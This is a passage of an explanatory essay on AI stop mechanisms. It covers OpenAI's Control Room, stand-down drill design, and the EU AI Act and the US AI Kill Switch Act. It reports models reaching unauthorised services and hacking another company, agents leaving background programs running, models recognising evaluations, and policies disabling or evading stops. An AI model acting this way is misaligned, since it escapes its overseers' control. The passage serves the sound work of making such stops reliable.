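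If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. If they accepted requests by default, anyone who could break the service could also disable the stop. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt every research job at once. That is tolerable for experiments, which mostly lose time, but rejecting requests by default is safe only where a lack of output is harmless. It would be unsafe for a walking robot that depended on a remote model for its balance, because the robot would fall over.

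OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models rather than in each job's code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considered job code unsuitable for a critical protection because it is decentralized and changes frequently. Each team would have had to include the check, and a bug in one experiment could have removed it. The software that runs the models has far fewer versions, and every research request passes through it, so the check works even when a job's code is broken. OpenAI's service for outside customers is more centralized and already has its own way to take models down, so it does not use Control Room.

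A training run in September 2026 shows what can happen without such a system. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes how a research model reached an outside service it was not supposed to use. According to Diario TI, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether it was meant to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

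Control Room lets staff reliably carry out a decision to stop, but it would not necessarily have ended the confusion about whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives. Even if the September reviewer had decided immediately, the model would have had about 18 minutes before anyone ordered it to stop.

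### What continues after the model stops

Detecting when to stop an agent is a separate problem from stopping it. OpenAI runs a second model alongside each of its reinforcement-learning jobs that use frontier models to review everything the model in training does. Bengio and colleagues recommend that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. Users who must approve many actions get used to approving them without looking, which makes human review a weaker safeguard. The same document cites Anthropic research in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than other users, but also interrupted their agents more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of reviewing each action.

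Actions already under way can also outlast the stop. Control Room cuts off the model's output but leaves the job's own code running. If the last output was a command to send a thousand emails, the code could keep sending them. To prevent this, an operator needs to add a second stop in the software that carries out commands or revoke the passwords and keys that software uses.

Delegated tasks are harder to find. If an agent starts a second agent under the same job identifier, Control Room stops both, whichever models they use. But a second agent that runs on another company's model would be out of reach, as would an ordinary program that needs no model, like the two that Ash started in *Agents of Chaos*. Bengio and colleagues list agents that start other agents as an unsolved problem. They also leave to future work how to retire an agent safely, including how to revoke its credentials and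 end its background tasks.

The operator therefore needs a record of everything the agent has started. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps this record itself, as part of a modest self-model. For a policy with no representation of its own activities, a job identifier and a command log kept outside the agent can partly replace that record, so the operator can still list and cancel those activities. The agent cannot misreport the outside record, but the record includes only what passes through the logged channels, and an entry such as "ran script" may not show what the script was for.

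Momentum is the corresponding problem for machines. Conrad and colleagues' simulated drone flies at 1.5 metres per second, so it would travel 52.5 metres in 35 seconds, more than twice the width of the area it crosses. Control Room was not meant for vehicles, but this distance shows why a robot needs a fast onboard stop, with a stop category that suits the machine, and cannot depend on a distant server to block the next output.

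Someone also has to decide when work can resume after a stop. After an incident in July 2026, in which models under test hacked another company, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Restarting in stages lets people check each job before it regains full access. A policy with an internal memory may need a further check, because its memory may not accurately reflect the situation after an override.

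### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, operators order a working system to stop, without warning, and record what happens. This tests the whole chain, including the people, rather than just the stop button. The experiments on robots and language-model agents suggest how to design these drills.

Operators should test the stop order at random moments throughout the task, because Liu and colleagues' mid-task takeovers revealed failures that rarely appeared when a policy ran from the beginning. Operators should also run the same task without the order, because an agent that was about to finish anyway can appear to have obeyed it.

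Drills should test requests and overrides separately. If the operator says "stop" and cuts off the model's output at the same moment, nobody can tell whether the agent would have complied. Some drills should disable the stop service itself, to check that the system refuses by default. Others should begin with a planted fault that the monitors must find, so that the measured time includes detection and the decision to act.

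Four quantities cover most of what can go wrong.

| Quantity | What to record | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time from the first sign of trouble to the order, and from the order to the last action | OpenAI's September run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert |
| Actions after the order | Commands run, messages sent or distance moved | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran about 2.5 more commands on average |
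| Tasks left running | Programs, other agents and outstanding requests | Ash left two background programs running |
| State at rest | Condition of objects, files and accounts | A robot arm left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle |

Operators should report the slowest stop as well as the average. If nine stops take one second each and a tenth takes 100 seconds, the average is 10.9 seconds, which describes none of them. Operators should also check the stopped robot more than once, because a robot that holds still at first may drift later, as some of Liu and colleagues' trained policies did when the test ran longer.

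Passing a few stop drills is weak evidence that a system stops reliably. If the drills are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes 59 consecutive passes, and ruling out 1% takes 299. The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies. A stop service that passes every drill when few jobs are running might fail when hundreds need stopping at once.

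Operators should also count unnecessary stops, because if a monitor often halts healthy jobs, staff may come to distrust it and hesitate when an alert is real. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, how many of those stops were false alarms, or how the system performed in independent tests.

An agent may also recognise a drill and comply for that reason alone. Bengio and colleagues treat models' ability to detect evaluations as a growing obstacle to safety testing. An outside stop is less vulnerable because it works the same way whether or not the agent recognises the drill. But the agent could still behave differently before the order, for instance by starting fewer background tasks. Holding some drills during ordinary work makes them harder to recognise.

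If the system is still learning, each drill is also an interruption that could bias what it learns. Designers can avoid this by running drills only after training ends or by using a safely interruptible learning method.

### Article 14 and the AI Kill Switch Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not deal with handback.

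The duty does not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose a different kind of duty. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the July hacking incident. Lieu is a Democrat, and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a Republican. Congress had not passed the bill by August, when an article on Lieu's website included a call to pass it before the end of the year.

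Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop or limit their models, and to use it when the Department of Homeland Security orders them to. The bill would not give the government a switch of its own. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them as a hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Few robot policies are likely to meet those thresholds.

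The department could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It could also issue one if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so a company might first have to restrict access or disable one capability. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check compliance through audits and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $2 million a day for violations in general and $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

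### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. The September run supports his concern, since the company that owned the system took hours to stop it even after seeing the alert. An order from a government department would add steps. However, the bill would also require companies to keep a way of stopping their models ready before any emergency. Lieu argues that companies currently have no legal obligation to do even that, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). This requirement could help even if the government never issued an order.

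Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and do no more. This is a risk if the law requires only that a switch exist, because an untested switch would satisfy it. Requiring drill results would make the minimum more demanding, though companies might then practise for the drill.

Another objection is that shutting down a widely used model can itself do harm, for example if a hospital or power company depends on it. The bill partly addresses this, since it could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Such a fallback is the equivalent of a safe state for a service with many users, and a drill could test it by checking whether those users can still work.

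A stop on a company's servers also cannot reach copies that run elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no engine checks for Control Room's permission. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and note that releasing them is irreversible. Server-side stops can therefore cover a company's newest models while the company keeps their weights private, but they cannot control similar abilities once those appear in open models.

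The hardest objection is that a system might actively resist being stopped. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Drills with ordinary agents cannot answer this question, because those agents are not trying to defeat the stop. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants kill switches in the hardware as well. In a talk covered in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he said that much safety work happens in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He argued that designers should make sure people can do so, but did not claim that anyone had lost that ability.

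A stop placed outside the policy doesn't need the policy's cooperation, but it works only if nothing the policy can do will disable it. An agent that understands the stop might disable it deliberately, and a simple policy could do so without understanding it, as A2C did in the 2017 gridworld. Designers therefore have to keep the stop's controls out of the policy's reach, even if the policy has no self-model.
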